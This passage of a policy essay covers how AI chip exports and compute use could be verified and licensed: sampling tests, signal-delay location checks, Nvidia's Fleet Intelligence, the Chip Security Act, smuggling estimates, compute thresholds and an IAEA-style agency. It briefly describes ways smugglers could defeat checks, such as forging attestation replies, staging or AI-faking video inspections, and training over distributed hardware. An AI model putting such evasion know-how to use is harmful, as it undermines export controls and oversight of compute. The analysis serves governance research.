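|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | Under 0.01% | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 5% |

If a fraction *p* of the chips are too fast, the laboratory needs to test about 3/*p* chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If it tests 300 chips and finds none, that is good evidence that fewer than 1 per cent are too fast, though a shipment of 50,000 could still contain 50 of them.

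The formula only works if the laboratory picks chips at random from the whole batch. If the exporter chose the 300 chips, the laboratory could infer nothing about the rest. Sampling matters less when the exporter has misdescribed the whole shipment, because chips of one model share a design and the first test would probably expose the mistake.

Measuring a chip's speed is routine engineering, but the test has probably had little use. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China under licence. The test also can't establish where a chip will go or what it will do there, so a chip bound for a hospital would get the same certificate as one bound for an army.

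### Counting chips on site

A BIS officer doing an end-use check at a data centre can compare the serial numbers in the racks with the exporter's records, but only if the company lets the officer in.

The sampling formula works here too. Suppose an exporter shipped 10,000 chips to a data centre and somebody has since removed 200 of them. An inspector who picks 150 serial numbers at random from the shipping records and looks for those chips has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The serial numbers have to come from the shipping records because a sample taken from the racks would include only chips that are still there.

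Such records go out of date when a buyer resells its chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that BIS require notification of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership of controlled AI chips. An inspector would then know who was supposed to have each chip.

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compared chip location checks that BIS could introduce within about a year. BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could carry them out.

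| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Effective | Takes a lot of staff and money, so it suits high-risk exports |
| Video inspection, with the auditor directing the camera | Cheaper than a visit | The operator can stage it or use AI to fake the video |
| Timing a signal to the chip | Cheap, and gives a location almost immediately | Reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse |

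Independent auditors would ease BIS's staff shortage, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar doubted that even this would fully end the shortage.

For now, manufacturers do some of the checking. Nvidia visits customers after delivery to confirm that its products are still in permitted locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply. Nvidia knows its products better than any government inspector, but it has a commercial interest in keeping the customers it checks.

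The United States and Singapore are investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed over suspected chip diversion, and the company denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying of Megaspeed's chips that "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". Nobody outside Nvidia has confirmed this count, and even an accurate count only establishes where the chips were on the day of the count.

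American authorities have reportedly hidden tracking devices in some server shipments that they thought might end up in China. OODA Loop's *Nvidia* attributes this to anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. A tracker in a crate can follow a suspect delivery only until someone unpacks the servers.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that can prove its identity can help prove its location. Many modern AI chips can prove their identity by attestation, which means signing a message with a secret key stored in the chip. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a signal and times the signed reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method and reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100.

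Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which lowers the limit to roughly 100 kilometres. Network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually even closer.

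Suppose an operator says a certain chip is in its data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the city sends the chip a message. If the reply arrives within 12 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,800 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is about 1,900 kilometres away, or anywhere farther north in China. But it could be in another Malaysian data centre or in Singapore.

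The method therefore works well for ruling out countries but not for identifying buildings. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expected it to show which country a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Satellite positioning would be more precise outdoors, but its signals are weak inside a building full of metal racks.

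A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner. As the Washington Examiner explains, a delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which looks suspicious. To make a chip in Shanghai seem to be in Malaysia, a smuggler would have to forge its signed reply. According to Voltgrid News, CSET says that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that software-based checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter smugglers who had to disguise thousands of chips for one large data centre.

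A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has been diverted, because congestion can also delay replies from chips that haven't been. Suppose smugglers have diverted 500 of 100,000 chips, and a check flags all 500 plus 1 per cent of the rest because of bad connections. About two thirds of the roughly 1,500 flags would be false. Avellar suggested using signal timing as a first check and following up anomalies with a video call or a visit, which would resolve most of these cases without accusing anyone.

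Some chips won't reply. They may be in storage, in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security, or with a smuggler who has disconnected them. An inspector still has to visit these chips, or at least see them on video.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes it as an optional service that monitors power use, temperature and location. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Tom's Hardware says that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

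In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the tool if they wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to its chips. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (firms whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and let customers prove the identity and location of their hardware in BIS audits.

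Nvidia supplied the figure of 100,000 itself, and no outside body has checked it. The company didn't say how many chips it has sold in total, when the requirement starts, which models it covers, or what happens to a cloud company that refuses. Without a stated start date or penalty, the requirement can't yet count as a working control, although Nvidia could enforce it by refusing to sell.

Fleet Intelligence works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attestation is not available on Hopper, the oldest generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The H200 is among the chips that BIS has been willing to consider for export to China, so the tool provides its weakest evidence where proof of location would be especially useful. The demonstration on H100s suggests that this limit comes from Nvidia's product rather than the chip.

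### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require such checks. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters include "chip security mechanisms" in advanced AI chips and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The bill gives the Commerce Department a lot of choice over the mechanism. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from that July, listed several options:

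- audits or inventories at the user's approved site
- certificates from an American-headquartered company that it still has secure control of its chips
- signals to a landmark server
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary chooses

These options vary widely in strictness. If the department accepted a yearly certificate, a chip could be missing for months before anyone noticed, whereas a signal sent each time the chip comes online could reveal a move within hours.

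The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster has an interest in the bill, nothing was in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account. But Nvidia's own software makes it plausible, at least for locating a chip within a country.

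The bill was close to becoming law in early December. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final package, the last lawmaker who had to do so. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. The Commerce Department would then have to choose the mechanisms, so location checks wouldn't start immediately.

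### Auditing customers

An unauthorised company can use a chip without moving it from its approved building. The main defence is the know-your-customer check that the data centre's operator makes before renting out chips. An outside auditor could examine contracts and payments to see whether the operator did this check properly.

Avellar recommended searching corporate filings for hidden owners and comparing a customer's declared use with its known business. An auditor would want to know, for example, why a shoe retailer wanted to rent 5,000 chips to train a language model. Avellar proposed these searches mainly for companies that buy chips, and said cloud providers could run similar checks on their own customers. Searching for hidden owners helps screen customers before a sale but doesn't monitor them afterwards.

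An auditor should start with the largest customers. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s. About 760 of them reach the November rule's threshold for restricted companies, so at most 26 customers can each rent that many at once. An auditor could examine each of these customers in detail. The auditor would probably find a single large customer with a Chinese parent, but could miss ten smaller ones that together exceed the threshold.

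An auditor who checks a random sample of customers can easily miss a single bad one. If one of a data centre's 200 customers is a front for a restricted company, an auditor who examines 20 at random has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The auditor also depends on the operator for the customer list. Comparing the list with payments and with the number of chips in use could reveal missing customers, since busy chips with no paying customer need an explanation.

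### Metering and hardware limits

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for it. The same records could show an outsider how much computing a customer might have done. A customer running 10,000 rented H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about 293 days to do 10^26 operations, so the records would give months of warning of a project that large.

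A customer can split its computing rental between two cloud companies, so somebody has to add up the records of both. A meter also can't show whether the customer is training a model, running a finished one or forecasting the weather.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. The chips' owner would keep a record of its training runs, and an inspector could check whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched that record. Sastry, Heim and colleagues discussed related hardware mechanisms in 2024.

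A later proposal, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, would keep the existing export controls and extend them only for chips with weaker security features. It suggests metering that detects violations without revealing sensitive data, as well as mechanisms that limit what a chip can do:

- Under offline licensing, a chip would need a valid digital licence to keep working fully, so a smuggled chip would lose much of its value when the licence expired.
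- Manufacturers could sell chips in fixed sets, which would make it harder to combine smuggled chips into a large cluster.
- A limit on communication between chips would slow the training of large models, which need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly.

These ideas are less mature than locating a chip by signal delay. The Foundation for American Innovation expects that even tamper-proof location checks in hardware would need significant further research. Designing a chip to detect a forbidden kind of work would probably need more research still, because training a harmless model involves much the same arithmetic as training a dangerous one.

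Foster nevertheless plans to introduce a bill early in 2027 that would require an active licence before a chip could run, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*. CSET had found signal-based checks the most efficient option but noted that they reveal smuggling only after it has happened and can't disconnect the chip. Offline licensing would address that weakness, but it would also give somebody the power to stop the customer's chips from working.

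### How many chips reach China illegally

The most common estimate is that smugglers diverted about 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, cites these figures. The average value would be roughly $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. If all the chips were H100s running together at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could do 10^26 operations in about three weeks, though smuggled chips are much more likely to be scattered among many buyers.

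That estimate has to include chips that nobody caught, so it is very uncertain, and giving a single figure of 140,000 makes it look more exact than it is. Investigators have traced much less in trade records. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, described routes through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries. According to Tom's Hardware, C4ADS identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. It also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, but purchases by a company under investigation don't prove that the hardware went to China.

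Prosecutors have alleged much larger schemes than those trade records show. The US Justice Department charged smuggling rings over attempts to export more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder. The Russian-language article *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026) mentions another case, in which prosecutors accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of organising shipments of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. These figures come from charges rather than convictions, and they can't simply be compared with the chip estimate, because a server contains other expensive parts and some shipments may never have arrived.

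*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg recently found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and that the manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed it had first shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. Blackwell chips support attestation, so a signal check could have shown that they were no longer near Malaysia if they were online and the owner was required to respond.

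According to ynet, Nvidia argues that smuggling is negligible compared with China's own chip production. That could be true even if the number of smuggled chips is large. On the evidence so far, diversion has clearly happened and probably involves billions of dollars, but nobody outside the smuggling networks knows the total within a narrow range.

Some evasion wouldn't show up in these figures. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Tracking Nvidia's exports wouldn't detect this, because the alleged deception was about who had ordered the chips from the factory.

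### Objections to built-in checks

Nvidia's most frequent objection is about security. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, part of an American plan for phone encryption that the government could unlock. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

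Supporters reply that a location check uses security features the chips already have and doesn't let anyone control the chips. Software experts told Reuters that such checks needn't weaken a chip's security, according to The Decoder. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* goes further and says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as kill switches, and doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one.

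The reply about security is convincing for signal timing, which needs only a signed answer and a clock, but it's much weaker for offline licensing. A chip that stops when its licence expires has a kind of kill switch by design. Anyone who stole the licensing key or blocked renewals might be able to shut down lawful users' computers, such as a hospital's, as well as smugglers'.

Foreign buyers may also distrust any feature that the American government requires. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a mandate would make American control over the technology seem to be growing. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in 2025 over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking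 and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied the claims. The episode suggests that buyers can become suspicious before any mandate exists, so avoiding one wouldn't remove their distrust.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says companies would prove where their own chips are without handing control to the government. They could also choose on-site audits for data centres that aren't connected to the internet. This should reassure a buyer who worries about remote access, but it won't satisfy one who objects to an American official knowing where its computers are.

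Trade secrets are a smaller problem for location checks than for the other methods. A landmark server has to record which chip replied and how long the reply took, but not what the chip is computing. A rival could still use a complete list of locations to work out how much capacity a company has. To avoid this, an operator could report only the chips that fail the check. Customer audits reveal more, since a cloud company's client list is valuable to its competitors. Snapshots of model weights could expose the product, unless the chip records only a digital fingerprint that can't be turned back into the weights.

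The checks also take up honest customers' time. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, said that customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He would still gladly install Nvidia's software if it helped get his customers' orders approved, but neither Nvidia nor BIS has promised that it will.

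## Which parts of these designs suit AI compute

AI chips are easier to control than cement before they leave the factory, because very few firms can make them and each chip has a serial number. After that they are harder to control, because their owners can rent them to strangers on other continents, who can use them for almost anything.

| Property | Cement | Industrial machinery | Nuclear items | AI chips | Effect on licensing chips |
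|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Many, in most countries | Many, in several countries | Few | One company makes almost all the advanced ones | Supervising suppliers is easier |
| Counting | By weight, which is hard once it is in a wall | By serial number | By weight and radioactivity | By serial number | Tracking deliveries is easier than for cement |
| Durability | Decades | Often decades | Decades or longer | A few years of competitive use | Checks must continue after delivery, but not for decades |
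| Moving it | Heavy, and fixed once it sets | Heavy | Hazardous, and leaves traces | Small and valuable | Preventing resale is harder |
| Use at a distance | No | Rarely | No | Yes | Checking the end user is harder |
| Obsolescence | Almost none | Slow | Slow | Fast | Lists need frequent revision, and delay costs more |
| Harmful use | Visible on site | Often visible in the parts it makes | Measurable, for example by enrichment | Looks like harmless use | Checking the end use is much harder |

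The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, as Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce international AI agreements. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An authority could therefore track every new chip from the factory, which is not possible with cement.

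Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, partly because it looked only for large sites. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container without cooling equipment that would look unusual from outside.

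### Thresholds that go out of date

A published list works for chips as it did for trailers, because a supplier can calculate a chip's TPP before signing a contract. But chip thresholds go out of date faster, partly because of evasion, as with the A800 and the H20, and partly because developers need less computing each year to reach the same capability. Researchers call this second trend algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data.

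Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent probability that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. It acknowledges that this guess might change from one day to the next.

Other estimates are scattered too:

- A study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the requirement halved every 8.4 months, which is about 2.7-fold a year.
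- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and got anything from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about ten. Its authors consider this method quite unreliable.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* weighted the trends at different capability levels by judgement. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed strict limits on AI training.

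A developer needs about 29,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, to reach a fixed limit of 10^26 operations in a 100-day training run. The table shows how many it would need at these rates to train an equally capable model later on.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | H100s now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 29,000 | 15,000 | 7,300 |
| Tenfold | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 |
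| Fiftyfold | 29,000 | 590 | 12 |

An authority that inspects only sites with more than 10,000 H100s would cover this project today. With tenfold progress, it would miss an equally capable project in about six months, and with twofold progress in about a year and a half. Satellites also have trouble finding smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten base this on a single study, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

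Small developers may benefit less than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in model design and training that help more when a developer has more compute. If that is right, a limit on small users becomes outdated more slowly than the table suggests. But the study extrapolated to 10^23 operations from experiments of up to 10^18.

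A fixed limit also covers more models each year, because developers keep spending more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. Reviewers would therefore have more applications to read even as the models below the limit became more capable. Raising the limit would reduce the number of applications but exempt more dangerous models from review. An authority could partly avoid this trade-off by requiring registration above a low limit and a licence above a higher one.

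A licensing system for AI compute has to be able to change its limits quickly, whichever limits it uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) suggests adjusting a limit when a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. A US bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make such changes much slower. It would require models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be tested before deployment, and a new definition of those models would need a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

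Limits on compute probably won't slow the ageing much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. That progress also makes chips already exported more useful, so an H200 sold to Shanghai under a 2026 licence could help train a better model in 2028 than it could when it arrived.

### Quantity, place and purpose

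A quantity limit works for compute only if somebody counts rented chips as well as purchased ones. A company that owns 400 H100s and rents 300 from each of two cloud providers can use 1,000, or about 15.8 million TPP, but no supplier knows of more than 400. Nobody adds up a company's compute the way one UN office could add up Iraq's atropine orders.

Most proposals focus more on chips than on rented compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and seven included a register of chip locations. Only two required compute providers to check their customers, and only one restricted cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

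The UN also based its atropine limit on ordinary civilian use, which changed little from year to year. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. A compute limit based on the previous year's use would therefore block a lot of ordinary business.

Monitoring where chips are suits AI compute better than monitoring what they are used for, because use is harder to track, especially once a model is trained. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. An authority that waited until after training would have to watch very small clusters, so it should concentrate on training.

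Regulators can sometimes physically restrict hardware instead of judging what a customer intends to do with it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would let countries keep running existing AI services but ban large training runs. Inspectors could limit how fast chips exchange data, which matters much more for training than for running those services, and then check that the connections comply.

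These controls rely on compute being concentrated, so they would work less well if developers learned to train large models over slow connections. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that recent methods have made it more feasible to use scattered hardware. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents one such method as a way around the concentration of compute.

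### What a wait costs

Chips become obsolete quickly, so a licensing delay wastes a larger share of a chip's useful life than of a machine tool's. The table uses two waiting times from the American evidence. The first is 38 days, BIS's average in 2023. The second is 180 days, because more than half of the firms in the CSIS survey reported average waits longer than that.

| Wait | Share lost if the chip is equally valuable throughout | Share lost if its value falls 30% a year |
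|---|---|---|
| 38 days | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| 180 days | 12.3% | 21% |

The calculation assumes that the chip has a useful life of four years, or 1,461 days, starting on the day the supplier could have delivered it, and that the buyer would have used it from then on. It also assumes that the buyer will retire the chip on the same date however late it arrives, because newer chips will have made it uneconomic. Neither the four years nor the 30 per cent was measured. With a six-year life and constant value, a buyer who waited 180 days would lose 8 per cent of the chip's lifetime value.

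On a $300 million order, a 12.3 per cent loss is about $37 million worth of use. A machine tool that lasts 20 years would lose only 2.5 per cent of its life in the same 180 days. A chip buyer that hasn't paid yet can limit the loss by switching to a newer model, if the licence allows it. But the buyer would still lose ground to competitors, because total compute capacity would rise by about 60 per cent during the wait at the growth rate Epoch AI reported.

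### Chips, data centres and training runs

The United States licenses chip exports, but a government could also license the operation of large data centres or large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four international proposals. The approximate chip numbers below assume that one H100 does about 10^15 operations per second.

| Proposal | Data centres | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
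| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | Licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 | Licence above 10^25 operations, ban above 10^27 |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | Licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 | Licence above 10^25, ban above 10^27 |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above 16 H100s | Monitoring above 10^22, ban above 10^24 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No limit given | Ban above 10^25 |

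The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues starts at a thousandth of the level in Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals. The disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI is, which no licensing procedure can settle.

The American bill closest to a training licence came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

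Other bills stop short of that:

- The Frontier Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The Commerce Secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to advanced models at least 21 days before release. The agency could offer guidance but not block the release, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains.
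- Another Warner bill would make data centres of 25 megawatts or more disclose their use of water and electricity. It treats them as heavy users of resources, so it wouldn't reveal who rents the chips.

In March, Sanders had also proposed a moratorium on new data centres in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop a data centre serving hospitals as well as one for weapons research, whereas a licence could distinguish between them.

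The superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors introduced it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on advanced models, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

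Export licensing is the easiest of the three options to enforce, because an authority can supervise a few suppliers. But a chip exporter may learn little about what happens after delivery. A training licence is closest to the possible harm, though a training run may last only three months and is easier to hide than a building. A data centre licence seems the best place for most conditions, because the operator stays in one place for years, knows its customers and has something to lose if the licence ends.

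Hardware could help enforce licence conditions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes offline licensing for very large training runs. A developer that passed an audit would get a time-limited licence, which the authority could end by refusing to renew it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the international proposals depend on mechanisms that don't yet exist at the standard they need.

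### An IAEA for AI

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites in many countries, so it is the usual model for an international AI inspectorate. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposed such an agency along with domestic regulation, an allied partnership to develop AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Robinson (2025) wants the United States and China to start negotiating immediately so that a first version can exist by 2028, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

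States accept IAEA inspections in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. An AI agreement could similarly let countries buy chips if they admit inspectors. This incentive would be strongest while a few firms in cooperative countries control the chip supply.

The IAEA checks whether a country's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. Inspectors could check that a declaration is correct by visiting the data centre and counting its chips. Checking completeness is much harder, because they would have to show that no undeclared data centre exists. Chips aren't radioactive, so they don't leave the physical traces that nuclear material does. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips could remain unaccounted for even after more tracing.

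*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies a deeper problem. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but they have no comparable way to measure what an AI system can do. This is a strong objection to having an agency certify models as safe, but a much weaker one to having an agency count chips.

Belfield answers critics who call AI too intangible or the IAEA a failure. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but it now has 178 members and conducts intrusive inspections. An AI agency could grow similarly, but it may have less time if thresholds become outdated as fast as the estimates above suggest. It would also need access to sensitive sites. Barnett warns that governments might refuse to include military data centres in any count, and then their rivals couldn't confirm that the declarations were complete.

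### The case against licensing compute

Licensing tends to protect companies that already have licences. A large cloud company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over many customers, while a new competitor may lack both the staff and the record that officials want to see. A high threshold mostly avoids this problem, because only rich companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations today. But if the authority keeps lowering the threshold to match algorithmic progress, smaller companies will need licences too. The Frontier Act scales its audits to a company's revenue and resources to limit this burden.

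The industry could also capture the authority meant to control it. King & Spalding reports that leading AI companies have proposed an industry-run regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body would have expertise that governments lack, but it would regulate its own members.

Government agencies can show favouritism too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November after President Trump lobbied it directly. This shows how close a licensing government can be to a company it regulates, though not that anyone interfered with a licence. Written reasons, public statistics and auditors that the company doesn't choose would make favouritism easier to detect.

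Giving the state control over compute could be dangerous in itself. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would give the new department complete access to AI companies' digital and physical infrastructure, and full authority to define "advanced" AI. It could also order companies to disconnect or disable dangerous systems, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). A government could use these powers against a company for political reasons.

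Petrie and colleagues offer a partial answer. A licence that officials can withhold gives them much more power over a particular company than a rule that applies equally to every chip. The authority should therefore rely on general rules as much as possible, and have to justify individual refusals to somebody outside it. But if the authority can change a threshold quickly, it can also misuse it.

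Another objection is that customers and developers will go abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a moratorium on new data centres would eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs and weaken American competitiveness, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. It said American data centres supported 4.7 million jobs in 2023, a figure that isn't limited to AI. A licence that most applicants receive would do far less economic harm than a moratorium.

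The risk of losing business depends on what the government licenses. Buyers have few alternative suppliers of the most advanced chips, at least for now, but a company can build a data centre or run a training project in another country. Domestic licensing of data centres or training projects would therefore also require agreements with other governments or controls on the chips used.

Critics such as Sara Hooker also argue that compute is a poor measure of risk, since a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that thresholds are imperfect and describes useful ones as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments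 can evaluate models well. It adds that a badly placed threshold does little harm if it only requires some companies to register, but that bans on deployment need more careful analysis.

Warner's bill selects models by capability instead of compute, covering those that perform well on tasks with serious security risks. Capability is a closer measure of the risk, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before training it. A government that wants to decide whether a training run may start still has to rely on compute, perhaps together with the type of training data.

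### One design and three applicants

A design that uses the better parts of the older systems could look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Public thresholds | Linked sites with more than 1,000 H100s, or the equivalent, need an operating licence, and exporters may ship advanced chips to them only if they have one. Operators report every training run above 10^25 operations. The authority reviews both limits every six months. |
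| Fast lane | Operators with two clean audits and working location checks get an answer on extra chips in 10 working days. |
| Binding deadlines | Other applicants get an answer in 60 days, including time for questions. If officials miss either deadline, a named senior official must decide within 10 more days. |
| Accredited auditor | The authority assigns the auditor and pays it from a fund that all operators contribute to. The auditor sees customers, payments and monthly chip use. |
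| Published statistics | Each quarter, the authority publishes applications received, approved, refused and pending, with waiting times, chips delivered and audit results. |

The design never approves an application just because officials are late, and operators can appeal against refusals and adverse audits.

**A cooperative data centre.** A cloud company with 4,000 H100s serves hospitals and car makers and wants 500 more. It has passed two audits, so it gets an answer in about 14 days, or 1 per cent of the chips' four-year life. In return, it shows an auditor its client list and pays into the fund. A new competitor without an audit record could wait 70 days, or nearly 5 per cent. The fast lane therefore gives established operators an advantage, which the authority could reduce by offering new ones an early audit.

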